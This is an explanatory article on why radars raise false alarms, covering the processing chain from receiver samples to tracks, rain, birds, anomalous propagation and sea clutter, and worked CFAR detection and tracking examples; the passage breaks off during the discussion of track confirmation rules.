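# Radar false alarms from weather and clutter, and the value of raw sensor data to human operators

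## What does a radar record, and what happens to it before anyone sees it?

Radar detects objects by transmitting radio waves and measuring the energy that comes back. Air traffic controllers, coastguards and armed forces use it to watch for aircraft, ships, missiles and drones at long range, at night and through cloud. Anything in the beam that reflects radio energy produces a return, or echo. Clutter means returns from things the operator is not looking for, such as rain, birds, waves and the ground. It causes many false alarms, which are reports of a target or threat where there is none.

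Mistaking a cloud for a threat could set off unnecessary defensive action, and missing a real threat could leave a ship open to attack (Davis, 2025). *Breaking through the clutter*, a US Navy article from December 2025, reports that the Dahlgren Division of the Naval Surface Warfare Center and Virginia Tech are trying to build machine-learning software that deals with clutter in shipboard radar automatically, using months or even years of data. Will DeStaffan, the graduate student working on it, calls clutter the biggest challenge that radar operators face in naval defence. He also wants operators to be able to see why the software made a decision. The article gives no test results.

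Radar has always been able to detect objects, but detection alone does not identify them. Cooperative aircraft identify themselves with a transponder, a radio that replies to a coded query with its own code. Missiles and rain showers have no transponder, so they must be identified from their echoes, which have usually passed through several stages of software before an operator sees anything.

### Range, direction and speed

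A pulse radar transmits a short burst of energy and then measures what arrives at the antenna until it transmits again. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, c, so an echo that arrives after a time t comes from a range R = ct/2, where the 2 accounts for the trip out and back. The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (2012) gives a working figure of 150 metres of range per microsecond of delay. The antenna provides direction by concentrating the energy in a narrow beam, so whatever produced the echo probably lies where the beam was pointing.

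*Advanced Signal Processing Techniques for the Detection of Surface Targets* (Thurber, 1983) describes the coastal radars that checked for stray boats before missile and gun tests off Point Mugu, California. Each antenna turned once every four seconds and sent out pulses lasting 0.1 microseconds in a beam 0.9 degrees wide. Pulses that short can separate objects about 15 metres apart in range. Resolution across the beam is much coarser, because the beam is about 580 metres wide at 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres).

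Those two dimensions, together with the height of the beam, define a resolution cell, the smallest volume whose returns the radar can separate from those around it. Echoes from everything inside a cell combine into a single measurement. If a fishing boat sits in a cell at 20 nautical miles, its echo arrives mixed with echoes from nearly nine thousand square metres of sea.

An object's radar cross-section measures how strongly it reflects radar, in square metres. It is the area of an imaginary reflector that would give the same echo while scattering equally in all directions. It can differ greatly from the object's physical size because it also depends on shape, material, viewing angle and radio frequency. Rain has a cross-section too, because the echoes from all the drops in a cell add together.

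A radar measures speed from the Doppler shift, the change in a return's frequency caused by motion towards or away from the radar. For a stationary radar the shift is 2Vf/c, where V is the closing speed, f the transmitted frequency and c the speed of light. The Navy handbook gives the example of an aircraft flying at 500 kilometres an hour and a radar operating at 10 gigahertz. The shift is about 9.2 kilohertz if the aircraft heads straight for the radar, but zero, as for a hillside, if it flies across the line of sight. Doppler therefore gives only radial speed, so a fast object can look stationary.

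In practice the radar measures the shift by comparing the echoes of successive pulses. Suppose the fishing boat approaches at 10 knots and the radar transmits a thousand pulses a second at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. Between pulses the boat moves 5 millimetres closer, which shortens the round trip by 10 millimetres, a tenth of a wavelength. The phase of each echo is therefore a tenth of a cycle ahead of the last. A radar that records phase can use this steady change to distinguish the boat's echo from that of a stationary object.

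### From the antenna to the threshold

The boat's echo passes through a receiver, which amplifies it and filters out frequencies unlike those of the transmitted pulse. A converter then turns the voltage into a stream of numbers. In a radar that records phase, each sample is a pair of numbers, usually written I and Q, which together give the strength and phase of the wave. These samples contain nearly all the information the radar will ever have about the boat. They exclude anything the receiver filtered out or was too insensitive to register.

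The next stage is a picture of echo strength, which engineers call radar video. *Understanding Radar Video, Plots and Tracks*, an explainer from Cambridge Pixel, which sells radar software, defines it as digitised samples of intensity against range for each direction the radar points. A screen can show one direction as a jagged line, or the full circle as a map with the radar in the middle. Video keeps the brightness and extent of every echo, along with the noise between echoes, but it discards phase and therefore most of the information about speed.

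Like most simple sea-surface radars, the Point Mugu radars did not supply phase, but Thurber's team recovered some of the Doppler information indirectly. When a moving boat and the sea share a cell, their waves alternately reinforce and cancel each other, so the combined echo flickers in strength at a rate that depends on the boat's speed relative to the waves. A digital filter working across four successive pulses could pick out this flicker. The filter also ignored any pulse much stronger than the others from its cell, on the assumption that another radar had caused it. That assumption is usually sound, but it means that software is excluding data well before there is anything like a detection.

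After filtering, the software compares each cell with a threshold and passes on only the cells above it, as detections. This step removes more information than any other in the chain. It discards faint echoes, along with the background texture that might have shown that a detection was the bright edge of something larger.

Most systems adjust the detection threshold to the surroundings, a method called constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection. *Complex VAE with Heavy-Tailed Likelihood for Radar Target Detection in Sea Clutter* (2026) explains that classical detectors build their test from neighbouring clutter samples and an assumed model of the background, whereas learned detectors use data to estimate the rule for separating targets from clutter. Both kinds need a threshold for deciding which echoes count as detections.

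### Why one threshold cannot remove both errors

Two probabilities describe how a threshold performs. The detection probability is the chance that a cell containing a target exceeds the threshold, and the false-alarm probability is the chance that a cell without a target does.

In the simplest case, the only background is electronic noise in the receiver, whose power varies from sample to sample and follows an exponential distribution. If the threshold is T times the average noise power, the false-alarm probability is e^(−T). If the cell also contains a target whose echo fluctuates in the same way and averages S times the noise power, the combined power averages 1 + S times the noise power, and the detection probability is e^(−T/(1+S)). Raising the threshold therefore lowers both probabilities.

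The table applies these formulas to a radar with Point Mugu's proportions. A 0.9-degree beam fits 400 times into a circle, and Thurber gives about 16,000 range cells per transmission as typical, so each turn of the antenna covers roughly 6.4 million cells.

| Threshold (multiple of average noise) | False-alarm probability per cell | False alarms per turn | Detection of a target at 20 times the noise | Detection of a target at 5 times the noise |
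|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 6,400 | 72% | 32% |
| 13.8 | 1 in 1 million | 6 | 52% | 10% |
| 18.4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 16 turns | 42% | 5% |

Going from the first row to the second removes almost every false alarm, but the radar also loses more than two thirds of its detections of the weaker target. That is a bad trade if the target is a small drone or a sea-skimming missile, but it may be a good one if the radar is directing ferries. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the formulas don't measure. A designer can improve one probability without worsening the other only with a stronger echo relative to the background, or with further information such as Doppler or another look.

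Very strong echoes occur more often in real clutter than models of receiver noise predict. Thurber reported measurements in sea, land and rain clutter and concluded that a low false-alarm rate can require a threshold 10 to 20 decibels higher than the noise model implies, or 10 to 100 times the power. Automatic trackers typically need a false-alarm rate between one in a million and one in 100 million at their input, and a threshold high enough to achieve that can miss small and medium-sized targets. His team chose a lower threshold and relied on later stages to remove the extra false alarms.

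### From detection to alarm

At Point Mugu the loose threshold let through 5,000 to 10,000 false alarms on each four-second turn. A boat or a breaking wave often registers in several neighbouring cells, so the next step merges each cluster into a plot, a single detection with a position and a time. That left 1,000 to 2,000 plots. Cambridge Pixel describes plot extraction as a search for regions of the video that meet intensity and size criteria. The plot keeps the centre of the region but discards its outline and everything around it.

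Standard message formats carry little of what the radar received. *Radar Data Exchange* (2011), a specification from EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, gives target reports fields for measured position, radial Doppler speed, received power and time, but none for a picture of the neighbouring echoes. A separate type of message carries a fairly simple image of areas of precipitation. A control centre that takes in only the target reports could therefore receive a plot from the edge of a storm without any indication that the storm was there.

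Tracking software then joins plots from successive turns into a track, the presumed path of one object. Thurber's version compared every new plot with those from the previous seven turns and kept it only if together they formed a plausible course for something moving at up to 35 knots. Between 8 and 200 targets were left, depending on the site and the number of pleasure boats in the area. In a trial lasting about an hour, only a few false alarms remained visible. However, eight turns take about half a minute. A missile at the speed of sound covers some ten kilometres in that time, so a ship's defences may have to act on much less evidence.

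A track carries a number, a velocity and usually some measure of quality. Plots that fitted no track have dropped out, and smoothing may have hidden jumps between those that did. Software called a classifier may then label a detection or track as aircraft, drone, bird or weather. The label may come with a score, but not with the measurements that made the case doubtful. Finally, a rule combines the label with position, speed and heading and raises an alarm, which leaves a symbol and a warning in place of the original millions of measurements.

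Limited capacity was always part of the reason for discarding so much data. The Point Mugu equipment digitised its video at 10 million 8-bit samples a second. The finished target reports could fit on a 9600-baud telephone line, which carries roughly eight thousand times less data.

### How raw is raw data?

"Raw data" can mean different things in radar. In the MathWorks software tutorial *I/Q Data Collection and Detection Generation*, the raw data are the I and Q samples from the receiver. The British manufacturer Navtech uses "raw" for two later stages. Its *Native Radar Output "Raw FFT"* applies the word to data that have already been through a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, and its *ASTERIX CAT-240 "Radar Video"* applies it to radar video. Cambridge Pixel points out that video is not strictly raw, since the radar may have processed the data to produce it.

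The form in which radar data is kept determines which processing mistakes an analyst can later correct. With receiver samples, the analyst can recalculate the Doppler shift, filter out the clutter differently and set a new threshold. With video, the analyst can still change the threshold, but the phase is lost. With plots, the analyst can redo only the tracking. Receiver samples also take the most resources to keep. *Getting Data Off the Radar*, the documentation of a student project using small radars, lists extra hardware, higher bandwidth and very large files among the drawbacks. The alternative it describes is to send only a handful of numbers per frame, which may be useless if the processing method later changes.

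A radar screen can show the operator raw video or a processed display, also called synthetic video. Raw video shows the amplified echoes, including noise, and the operator interprets them. For a processed display, a computer removes the noise and clutter and marks each target it recognises with a precise symbol. The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division handbook illustrates one scene in both forms. The processed version omits a weak target and adds a symbol to a doubtful echo, though the handbook notes that the computer may have been right about the doubtful echo.

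An operator cannot always switch between target reports and radar video, because a console that receives only the reports has no echoes to display. The family of standards that carries target reports has had a separate format for video since 2009, and Cambridge Pixel notes that naval command systems now routinely use these standards.

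## Why can weather, birds and layers of air look like a target?

A radar can receive as much energy from a shower as from an aircraft. Each raindrop is only a few millimetres across, but at a range of tens of kilometres a single resolution cell can contain billions of them. Birds can resemble some drones because they fly at similar speeds. A layer of warm air can bend the beam so that the radar receives echoes from ground far beyond the normal horizon.

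### How a drop returns an echo

When a radio wave passes a drop of water much smaller than its wavelength, the wave's electric field drives the charges in the drop back and forth. The drop then acts as a tiny aerial and radiates in all directions, including back towards the radar, a process called Rayleigh scattering. The strength of the oscillation is proportional to the drop's volume, and so to the cube of its diameter. The radiated power is proportional to the square of that strength, and so to the sixth power of the diameter. Charges that oscillate faster also radiate more, so halving the wavelength multiplies the power by 16.

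A teaching exercise, the University of Oklahoma's *Rayleigh & Mie scattering cross section calculations*, gives the radar cross-section of one drop as

σ = π⁵|K|²D⁶/λ⁴

where D is the diameter, λ is the wavelength and |K|² measures how strongly the material responds to the wave. Northern Vermont University's *Radar Equation for Distributed Targets* puts |K|² at 0.93 for water and 0.197 for ice, so an ice particle returns about a fifth as much as a water drop of the same size.

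A typical cloud droplet is about 0.02 millimetres across and a raindrop might be 2 millimetres, a hundred times wider. Because the returned energy rises with the sixth power of the diameter, the raindrop returns as much energy as a trillion droplets, though it holds only as much water as a million. Most radars therefore detect rain, wet snow and hail far better than the cloud itself, which can return almost nothing even when it is thick enough to hide the sun. When someone blames a false alarm on "dense cloud", the echo probably came from precipitation inside or below the cloud.

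The formula works only for small particles. The Oklahoma exercise sets the limit at a sixteenth of the wavelength, or about 6 millimetres for a 10-centimetre radar and 2 millimetres for a 3-centimetre radar. Northern Vermont University's *Rayleigh and Mie Scattering* gives slightly lower limits of 5 and 1.5 millimetres. Large hail exceeds the limit at both wavelengths, and large raindrops exceed it at 3 centimetres. Above the limit, the echo rises and falls as particle size increases, instead of climbing steadily.

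### Rain compared with an aircraft

To find the echo of a whole shower, meteorologists add up D⁶ for every drop in a cubic metre. They call the total the reflectivity factor, Z. The cross-section per cubic metre is then

η = π⁵|K|²Z/λ⁴

and a common rule for estimating Z from the rainfall rate R, in millimetres an hour, is Z = 200R^1.6. The Office of the Federal Coordinator for Meteorological Services and Supporting Research's *Federal Meteorological Handbook No. 11* (2005), a manual for the US weather radar network, describes this rule as a good general one for rain but not valid for snow.

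The rule gives steady rain of 4 millimetres an hour a Z of about 1,840 mm⁶ per cubic metre. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, η is then about 5.2 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per cubic metre. At 50 kilometres, a round radar beam 1.5 degrees wide is 1.3 kilometres across, and a one-microsecond pulse makes each cell 150 metres deep, so a cell contains about 200 million cubic metres. Multiplying this volume by η gives a cross-section of about 1 square metre. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, the same rain has a cross-section 123 times larger, about 130 square metres, because η is inversely proportional to λ⁴.

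The table repeats the calculation for other conditions. The cloud in the first row produces no rain and has a reflectivity of −10 dBZ. The dBZ scale is logarithmic, and −10 dBZ corresponds to a Z of 0.1.

| What fills the cell, at 50 km | Cross-section at 10 cm | Cross-section at 3 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud without rain (−10 dBZ) | 0.00006 m² | 0.007 m² |
| Light rain, 1 mm/h | 0.1 m² | 14 m² |
| Steady rain, 4 mm/h | 1 m² | 130 m² |
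| Heavy rain, 25 mm/h | 20 m² | 2,400 m² |

The federal handbook gives a large aircraft a radar cross-section of tens of square metres. In this example, the cross-section of steady rain is well below that at a wavelength of 10 centimetres and above it at 3 centimetres. *Radar Basics*, from radartutorial.eu, describes the cross-section of weather as normally much larger than an aircraft's, but here that is true only at the shorter wavelength or in very heavy rain.

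Missiles and small drones generally reflect much less radar energy than a large aircraft, though the amount varies with their shape and the angle of view. Suppose, for illustration, that one has a radar cross-section of 0.01 square metres. Steady rain in the same cell would reflect a hundred times as much at a wavelength of 10 centimetres and 13,000 times as much at 3 centimetres. Even the cloud without rain would reflect nearly as much as the object at 3 centimetres. The objection to "dense cloud" is therefore weaker for a short-wavelength radar sensitive enough to look for very small objects.

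Rain also hides aircraft more easily at longer range. The beam spreads as it travels, so a cell farther away contains more rain, while an aircraft stays the same size. At 10 kilometres, the steady rain has a cross-section of only 0.04 square metres at a wavelength of 10 centimetres and 5 square metres at 3 centimetres. The power received from the aircraft falls with the fourth power of range, while the power received from the rain falls only with the square. A drone that is clear near the radar can therefore be hidden by rain of the same intensity farther away.

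These figures are rough. The calculation treats the beam as equally strong across its width, and using the handbook's more realistic beam shape would lower every value by about 28 per cent. It also assumes that rain fills the cell, although a beam more than a kilometre high may pass partly above a shower. It ignores how much rain along the way weakens the beam, which is usually less than a decibel at a wavelength of 10 centimetres but can be much more at 3. The Rayleigh formula does not hold for large drops at 3 centimetres, so the heavy-rain value there is the least reliable.

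The figures are also averages. As the drops move, their combined echo fluctuates, and its power follows the same exponential distribution as receiver noise, so about one measurement in 150 is more than five times the average. A uniform area of rain can therefore produce isolated strong echoes.

### Snow, hail and the melting layer

Dry snow returns much less power to a radar than rain with the same water content, and US weather radars sometimes switch to a more sensitive mode to observe it, according to Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's *Radar Equation*. A good radar can still detect ice clouds. In *The Retrieval of Ice Water Content from Radar Reflectivity Factor and Temperature*, Hogan, Mittermaier and Illingworth compared a 10-centimetre radar's scans of these clouds with measurements from an aircraft.

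Snow becomes a strong reflector when it starts to melt. A wet snowflake responds to radio waves much as water does, but it is still the size of a snowflake, and wet flakes stick together to form bigger ones. Once they have melted completely, they shrink into raindrops, which fall at about 5 metres a second, compared with 1.3 for the snow, and so are more thinly spread. Both changes weaken the echo, which leaves a thin layer of strong echoes just below the freezing level. Meteorologists call this layer the bright band.

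According to the federal handbook, the band averages 7 decibels stronger than the snow above it and 6.5 decibels stronger than the rain below, or roughly five times the power. Large wet flakes can raise the difference to 15 decibels, about 30 times the power. In an example from Springfield, Missouri, in January 2003, the band lay at about 2,700 metres, less than 200 metres below the freezing level.

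A tilted beam crosses this layer over only a short span of ranges, so it can look on screen like a narrow arc of intense rain. A radar that measures height or scans at several angles can identify the layer by its nearly constant height. Convective storms, the kind that produce thunder and heavy showers, have no clear bright band, but they can contain hail, which is large and often wet.

General Tomasz Drewniak, a former inspector of the Polish air force, told the news site Interia (2026) that modern three-dimensional radars resist weather fairly well, but that clouds with a large electric charge or ice crystals are hard to judge. He gave no measurements, and the scattering law only partly supports him, because it has no term for charge and dry ice crystals reflect less than water. But strongly charged clouds often contain hail and heavy rain, which could explain the link he described.

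### Why Doppler filters leave rain on the screen

Radars remove most echoes from hills and buildings by filtering out returns with little or no Doppler shift. Rain passes through this filter because the wind carries it along. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, a shower drifting towards the radar at 10 metres a second has an average shift of 200 hertz, the same as a drone approaching at that speed.

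A shower's radial speed also depends on its direction from the radar. In a west wind, showers west of the radar approach it and those to the east recede, while showers to the north and south move across the beam and have almost no radial speed. Dufton and Collier (2015) point out in *Fuzzy logic filtering of radar reflectivity to remove non-meteorological echoes* that a filter for stationary ground can remove real rain along that north-south line. It may therefore erase a shower to the north and leave an identical one to the east.

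Gusts, changes in wind with height and differences between drops also make rain move at a range of speeds, which spreads its return over a range of Doppler shifts. The federal handbook gives a typical standard deviation of 1 metre a second for widespread, steady rain and 4 metres a second for convective storms. Most of the energy from a convective storm approaching at 10 metres a second therefore falls between about 2 and 18 metres a second. A small drone could fly at any speed in that range without producing a separate Doppler peak.

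A missile is much faster, but a pulsed radar can still confuse it with rain. The radar cannot tell a phase change of a tenth of a cycle between pulses from one of a cycle and a tenth. The handbook gives the resulting trade-off as

v × r = cλ/8

where v is the highest speed the radar can measure without ambiguity and r is the greatest range at which it can tell which pulse an echo belongs to. For a 10-centimetre radar that covers 150 kilometres, v is 25 metres a second in either direction. Measured speeds then repeat every 50 metres a second, so a missile approaching at 310 metres a second gives the same reading as a shower approaching at 10. Changing the pulse rate exposes the difference, because the missile's false reading changes and the shower's true one does not. That takes extra pulses, and so extra time.

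Designers could widen the filter to remove slow rain, but they would lose more real targets. SKYbrary's *Radar Clutter* (2025), an article in an aviation safety encyclopaedia, warns that filters for stationary objects can already suppress hovering helicopters and aircraft flying across the beam.

Some radars gain extra information by transmitting waves in both horizontal and vertical orientations. Falling raindrops flatten slightly, so they return more of the horizontal wave, and the ratio between the two echoes is called differential reflectivity. A second measure, the correlation coefficient, describes how closely the two echoes vary together. Typical values from Dufton and Collier's review of earlier measurements are:

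| Source of the echo | Differential reflectivity | Correlation coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.2 dB in drizzle to over 4.5 dB for very large drops | Above 0.97 |
| Insects | 2 to 9 dB | Below 0.7 |
| Ground | Widely spread, averaging about 0 dB | Below 0.7 |

Differential reflectivity alone cannot separate insects from large raindrops, because their values overlap. Correlation separates them better, although it is lower in melting snow and other mixtures than in pure rain. Both measures combine the echoes from everything in a radar cell, so a drone's weak echo inside strong rain may hardly change them.

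### Bent beams and distant ground

The refractive index of air, a measure of how much it slows radio waves, normally falls with height by about 4 parts in 100 million per metre. This bends a radar beam slightly downwards, but less sharply than the Earth's surface curves, so a beam aimed at the horizon gradually gains height.

Engineers simplify the geometry by drawing the beam as a straight line above an imaginary, larger Earth. The federal handbook multiplies the Earth's radius a by

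k = 1 / (1 + (a/n) × dn/dh)

where n is the refractive index and dn/dh its rate of change with height. The normal rate gives a k of about 4/3. If the index falls about four times as fast, the denominator reaches zero and the beam follows the surface of the Earth. If it falls faster still, the beam bends down into the ground or sea and returns echoes from places the radar normally cannot reach. This is anomalous propagation.

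Air can bend a radar beam toward the ground when temperature rises with height, when moisture drops sharply with height, or both. This can happen on clear nights, when the ground and the air just above it cool, or when warm, moist air moves over cold water. The cold air that spreads out beneath a thunderstorm can also cause it. The handbook calls this cause infrequent but very important because it occurs so close to the storm. False ground echoes may then appear beside real rain and are easy to mistake for it.

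In *Detection of Weather Radar Clutter*, Bøvith, Nielsen and Hansen (2008) studied data from Danish weather radars and describe anomalous propagation as quite normal, despite its name. Their examples include echoes from mountains in Norway and Sweden, and patches over the Baltic Sea on a day when a satellite image showed clear sky. These echoes resemble rain on a weather display. On an air-defence radar, a strong echo from a distant headland could look like an object in the air, particularly if the radar does not measure height.

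Several features help identify such echoes. Those from land hardly change from one scan to the next, and they often form large irregular areas with no Doppler shift. Their strength can vary by more than 20 decibels within a kilometre. Bøvith and colleagues add that bent beams affect only the lowest scan angles, so the echo should disappear when the antenna points higher. That test is less useful for telling these echoes from a shallow shower or a low-flying drone, which a higher beam may also miss.

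Doppler filtering generally removes the land echoes if it is switched on in the right area. However, many radars of the type in the handbook apply the filter where a map shows known clutter, and anomalous echoes usually appear elsewhere, so an operator may have to recognise the signs and turn on the filter by hand. The radar may also show distant ground as much too close. If the echo returns after the next pulse has left, the radar may measure the delay from that later pulse.

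Real objects can appear in the wrong place without any unusual weather. SKYbrary describes a signal that travels from the radar to an aircraft, then to the ground and back to the radar, which makes a second aircraft appear at a false position. Antennas also transmit and receive a little energy in side beams, so an object to one side can appear in the direction of the main beam. On US weather radars, an object in the strongest side beam must reflect more than 100,000 times as much as one in the main beam to give an equal echo. Storms rarely contain such a contrast, but a large building close to the radar may reflect strongly enough.

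### Echoes from clear air

Layers of air can also return an echo themselves. Turbulence mixes warm air with cool air, or moist air with dry air, which creates small variations in refractive index. Variations similar in size to the radar's wavelength scatter a little of its energy back.

The echo is usually very weak. The federal handbook gives its cross-section per cubic metre as 0.39 C²λ^(−1/3), where C² measures the strength of the variations and averages about 10⁻¹⁴ m^(−2/3). In the 50-kilometre cell used above, that comes to about 0.000002 square metres at 10 centimetres, about one-thirtieth that of the cloud without rain. An average layer would not be mistaken for an aircraft, though C² varies greatly with the weather and some layers return far more. Air layers are much more likely to cause a false alarm by bending the beam than by returning an echo.

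When a sensitive radar does detect such a layer, its echo can look like thin cloud or light rain. Comparing echoes at two wavelengths can help tell them apart, because going from 10 centimetres to 3 strengthens the echo from small raindrops 123 times but the echo from turbulent air only about one and a half times. Few sites have two radars covering the same air, so this check is often unavailable. The layer's limited depth and its movement with the wind also help identify it, although light rain drifts with the wind too.

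### Birds and insects

Insects account for many echoes from apparently empty air. The federal handbook gives a radar cross-section of about 0.00001 square metres for a very small object of this kind. A thousand of them in the 50-kilometre cell would add up to 0.01 square metres, which takes only one insect in every cube of air about 60 metres on a side. A swarm can therefore look like light rain, and it drifts with the wind much as rain does. Its low correlation coefficient helps to identify it, as does a cloudless sky, which rules out rain. Dufton and Collier say that people can easily pick out such unwanted echoes by eye, particularly on a clear day, but they did not test how well people do it.

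Birds are more troublesome because they fly under their own power. They can cross the wind, turn, and hold a steady course for many kilometres. British radar operators in the 1940s and 1950s called unexplained echoes "angels", and many of these turned out to be migrating birds. According to Drewniak, a flock is similar to a drone in speed and size, and flocks set off air-defence alerts in Poland and Lithuania in September 2026.

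The shape of an echo does little to distinguish a single bird or a tight flock from a target. Anything much smaller than the radar beam appears as wide as the beam, so a goose, a drone and an airliner can all produce a blob of the same width. US weather radars use this to remove birds and aircraft together, as small isolated echoes that interfere with wind measurements. Air-defence software cannot remove all such echoes without also deleting the objects it is meant to find.

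Movement gives better evidence of whether an echo comes from birds or a drone. A flock may spread out, divide or change height, and its echo may pulse with the birds' wingbeats if the radar observes it for long enough. A drone's propellers can also produce small Doppler shifts of their own. The wingbeat pulses and propeller shifts are both faint, and a radar that sweeps past once every few seconds may record neither. Polarisation can rule out rain, but the object could still be a bird or a drone.

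### Waves, wind turbines and chaff

The sea moves, so its echoes have a Doppler shift and pass through filters meant to remove echoes from land. *Development of a New Inanimate Class for the WSR-88D Hydrometeor Classification Algorithm* (Kurdzo, Veillette and colleagues, 2017) describes sea echoes as a serious source of contamination for many types of radar. At Langley Hill on the coast of Washington State, where the lowest beam points 0.2 degrees above horizontal, they can fill the western half of the low scans.

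A steep or breaking wave can return a short, strong echo called a sea spike, which may resemble a small boat or a missile flying just above the water. Spikes usually fade within seconds and do not continue along a plausible course. Thurber's tracker at Point Mugu used this behavior to discard them.

Filtering can remove the echo from a wind turbine's stationary tower, but the moving blades produce a spread of Doppler shifts that changes as they turn. In an image from Bøvith and colleagues, the echoes from the Horns Rev wind farm, off the west coast of Denmark, look just like the small showers around it. In an animation, the showers drift with the wind while the wind farm stays in place. On an air-defence radar, a turbine could look like a slow, low-flying aircraft. Its fixed position distinguishes it, but ignoring echoes from that position would also hide a real aircraft passing over it.

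Aircraft and ships release chaff, clouds of metal-coated fibres, to imitate a target on radar. The fibres are cut to a length that resonates with the radar's wavelength, so a small amount produces a large echo. US forces also use chaff in training, so it regularly appears on weather radars. It drifts with the wind and can form long trails that resemble bands of rain. Kurdzo and colleagues found that its correlation coefficient is usually between 0.2 and 0.8, lower than that of rain, and that the phase difference between its horizontal and vertical echoes varies erratically from place to place. Sea clutter, smoke from large fires and some radio interference show the same pattern, so the pattern helps to rule out rain but not to tell the other sources apart.

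## How do automatic detection and tracking turn clutter into a false track?

Software turns clutter into a false track by reporting some of the echoes as detections and then joining several of those detections into the path of one object. An operator can do both jobs by eye, and Thurber thought that worked well when there were few targets and little interference. He argued that only automatic detection gives reliable and repeatable results in crowded or cluttered scenes. However, automatic detection relies on assumptions about the background that often fail in storms and rough seas.

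### Setting a threshold from neighbouring cells

A fixed threshold works well if the designer knows the strength of the background, but a shower can multiply that strength within minutes. A CFAR detector therefore re-estimates the background for every cell it tests. *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors* (2017) states the formal requirement that the designer must be able to choose the threshold multiplier without knowing the clutter power.

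The standard version is cell-averaging CFAR. For each cell it tests, the software skips a few guard cells on either side and averages the power in N reference cells beyond them. It multiplies this average by a factor α to get the threshold, and reports a detection if the power in the tested cell exceeds it. The guard cells keep a target's own echo from raising the average, and therefore the threshold. *CT-CFAR* (2025), which proposes a newer detector, describes them as the usual protection against adjacent targets too.

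The value of α follows from the distribution of the background. Suppose that the power in every cell is independent and exponentially distributed, with an unknown average μ. The tested cell then exceeds a threshold t with probability e^(−t/μ). Here t is α times the mean of the reference powers x₁ to x_N, so for one particular set of reference cells the probability is

e^(−α(x₁ + … + x_N)/(Nμ))

The overall false-alarm probability is the average of this expression over all the values that the reference cells might take. Because the cells are independent, the average splits into N equal factors, one for each reference cell. Each factor is the average of e^(−αx/(Nμ)) for an exponentially distributed x, which comes to 1/(1 + α/N). Therefore

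Pfa = (1 + α/N)^(−N), and so α = N(Pfa^(−1/N) − 1)

Because the unknown μ cancels out, the same α gives the same false-alarm probability in receiver noise, drizzle or a downpour, as long as the tested cell and all its reference cells have the same average power.

With 16 reference cells and a false-alarm probability of one in a million, α is about 21.9. If the background were known exactly, the threshold would need to be only 13.8 times the average. The higher threshold allows for times when all 16 reference cells happen to be weak, but it also reduces detections. A target whose echo averages 20 times the noise exceeds it 36 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent if the background were known.

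Using more reference cells reduces this loss. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) uses the same formula with 56 reference cells and 25 guard cells on simulated data. With 56 reference cells, α falls to 15.7 for a false-alarm probability of one in a million. But a larger window is more likely to include two different kinds of background.

### The edge of a storm

Suppose the tested cell lies just inside a band of rain whose average power is ten times the receiver noise. Eight of its reference cells also contain rain, and the other eight contain only noise. The reference power averages 5.5 times the noise, so the threshold is about 121 times the noise. In the middle of the storm, where all 16 reference cells contain rain, it would be 219 times the noise. The threshold at the edge is therefore little more than half as high as it should be.

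In the derivation above, each reference cell containing rain still contributes a factor of 1/(1 + α/N). Each clear cell now contributes only 1/(1 + α/(10N)), because its power is a tenth of the power in the tested cell. The false-alarm probability is

(1 + 1.371)^(−8) × (1 + 0.137)^(−8) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁴

or about 360 times the design value. If the edge of the storm runs through a thousand cells, it will produce a false detection roughly once every three turns of the antenna. Heavier rain makes this only moderately worse. However strong the rain, the eight rainy reference cells keep the probability below one in a thousand.

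The table extends the example to four positions and adds the chance of detecting a target whose echo averages 20 times the noise.

| Position of the tested cell | Average threshold (multiple of noise) | False-alarm probability | Chance of detecting the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, far from the storm | 22 | 1 in 1 million | 36% |
| Clear air, just outside the edge | 121 | 1 in 2 trillion | 1.1% |
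| Rain, just inside the edge | 121 | 1 in 2,800 | 3.4% |
| Rain, deep inside the storm | 219 | 1 in 1 million | 0.2% |

Deep inside the storm, the detector keeps its false-alarm rate exactly as designed, but as a result it misses almost every appearance of the target. Just outside the edge, the target is in clear air, but the detector still misses it because half the reference cells contain rain. Someone watching only plots would not notice either failure, because a missed target produces no plot.

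Another aircraft can have the same effect as rain. In clear air, if one of the 16 reference cells contains a second target of equal strength, the chance of detecting the first falls from 36 to 16 per cent. Two drones flying a few hundred metres apart can therefore make each other harder to detect.

*Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018), a survey of detectors for radar images, compares several other ways of combining the reference cells and lists a weakness for each. Greatest-of CFAR averages the two halves of the window separately and uses the higher result. At the edge of the storm in the example, this lowers the false-alarm probability to about 1 in 19,000, still some 50 times the design value. It also worsens masking, reducing the chance of detecting the target just outside the edge from 1.1 to 0.2 per cent.

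Smallest-of CFAR uses the lower half instead, which helps when a second target lies on one side. But at the edge of a storm it compares rain with clear air, and the false-alarm probability in the example rises to almost 4 per cent. Ordered-statistic CFAR ranks the reference cells by power and uses one of them, such as the twelfth weakest of 16, so up to four cells with strong echoes from other targets have little effect on the threshold. If eight cells are clear, however, the twelfth weakest is one of the weaker rain cells, and the threshold is again too low for the rain.

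### Echoes with more extremes than the model allows

All of these figures assume that echo power is exponentially distributed. That is reasonable for a uniform area of rain, but less so for sea and land clutter, where strong echoes are more frequent and the distribution has "heavy tails".

In a calm patch of sea, one cell in a hundred might contain a breaking wave whose echo averages ten times that of the water around it. When the detector tests a cell with a wave in it, nearly all the reference cells contain ordinary sea, so the wave exceeds the threshold about 12 per cent of the time. Over the whole patch, the false-alarm probability is then more than one in a thousand, which is over a thousand times the design value. The waves hardly change the average power of the sea, so a threshold based only on that average does not rise enough to compensate.

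Thurber's processor dealt with this by sampling the surroundings to estimate the distribution of the echoes, including how widely they varied. When the spread was wider, it set a higher threshold and, as usual, missed more of the weaker targets.

### From detections to a track

Tracking software can reject false detections that get past the detection stage. A common rule is to start a track only if a position produces detections on at least three out of five scans (turns of the antenna).

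Such a rule works very well against independent noise. If a cell gives a false detection on one scan in a thousand, the chance of at least three in five scans is about 10 × (1/1,000)³, or one in 100 million. But the rule also misses some real targets. A target that the radar detects on 36 per cent of scans meets the condition in any given five scans only 26 per cent of the time, and the software needs at least three scans to confirm a track.

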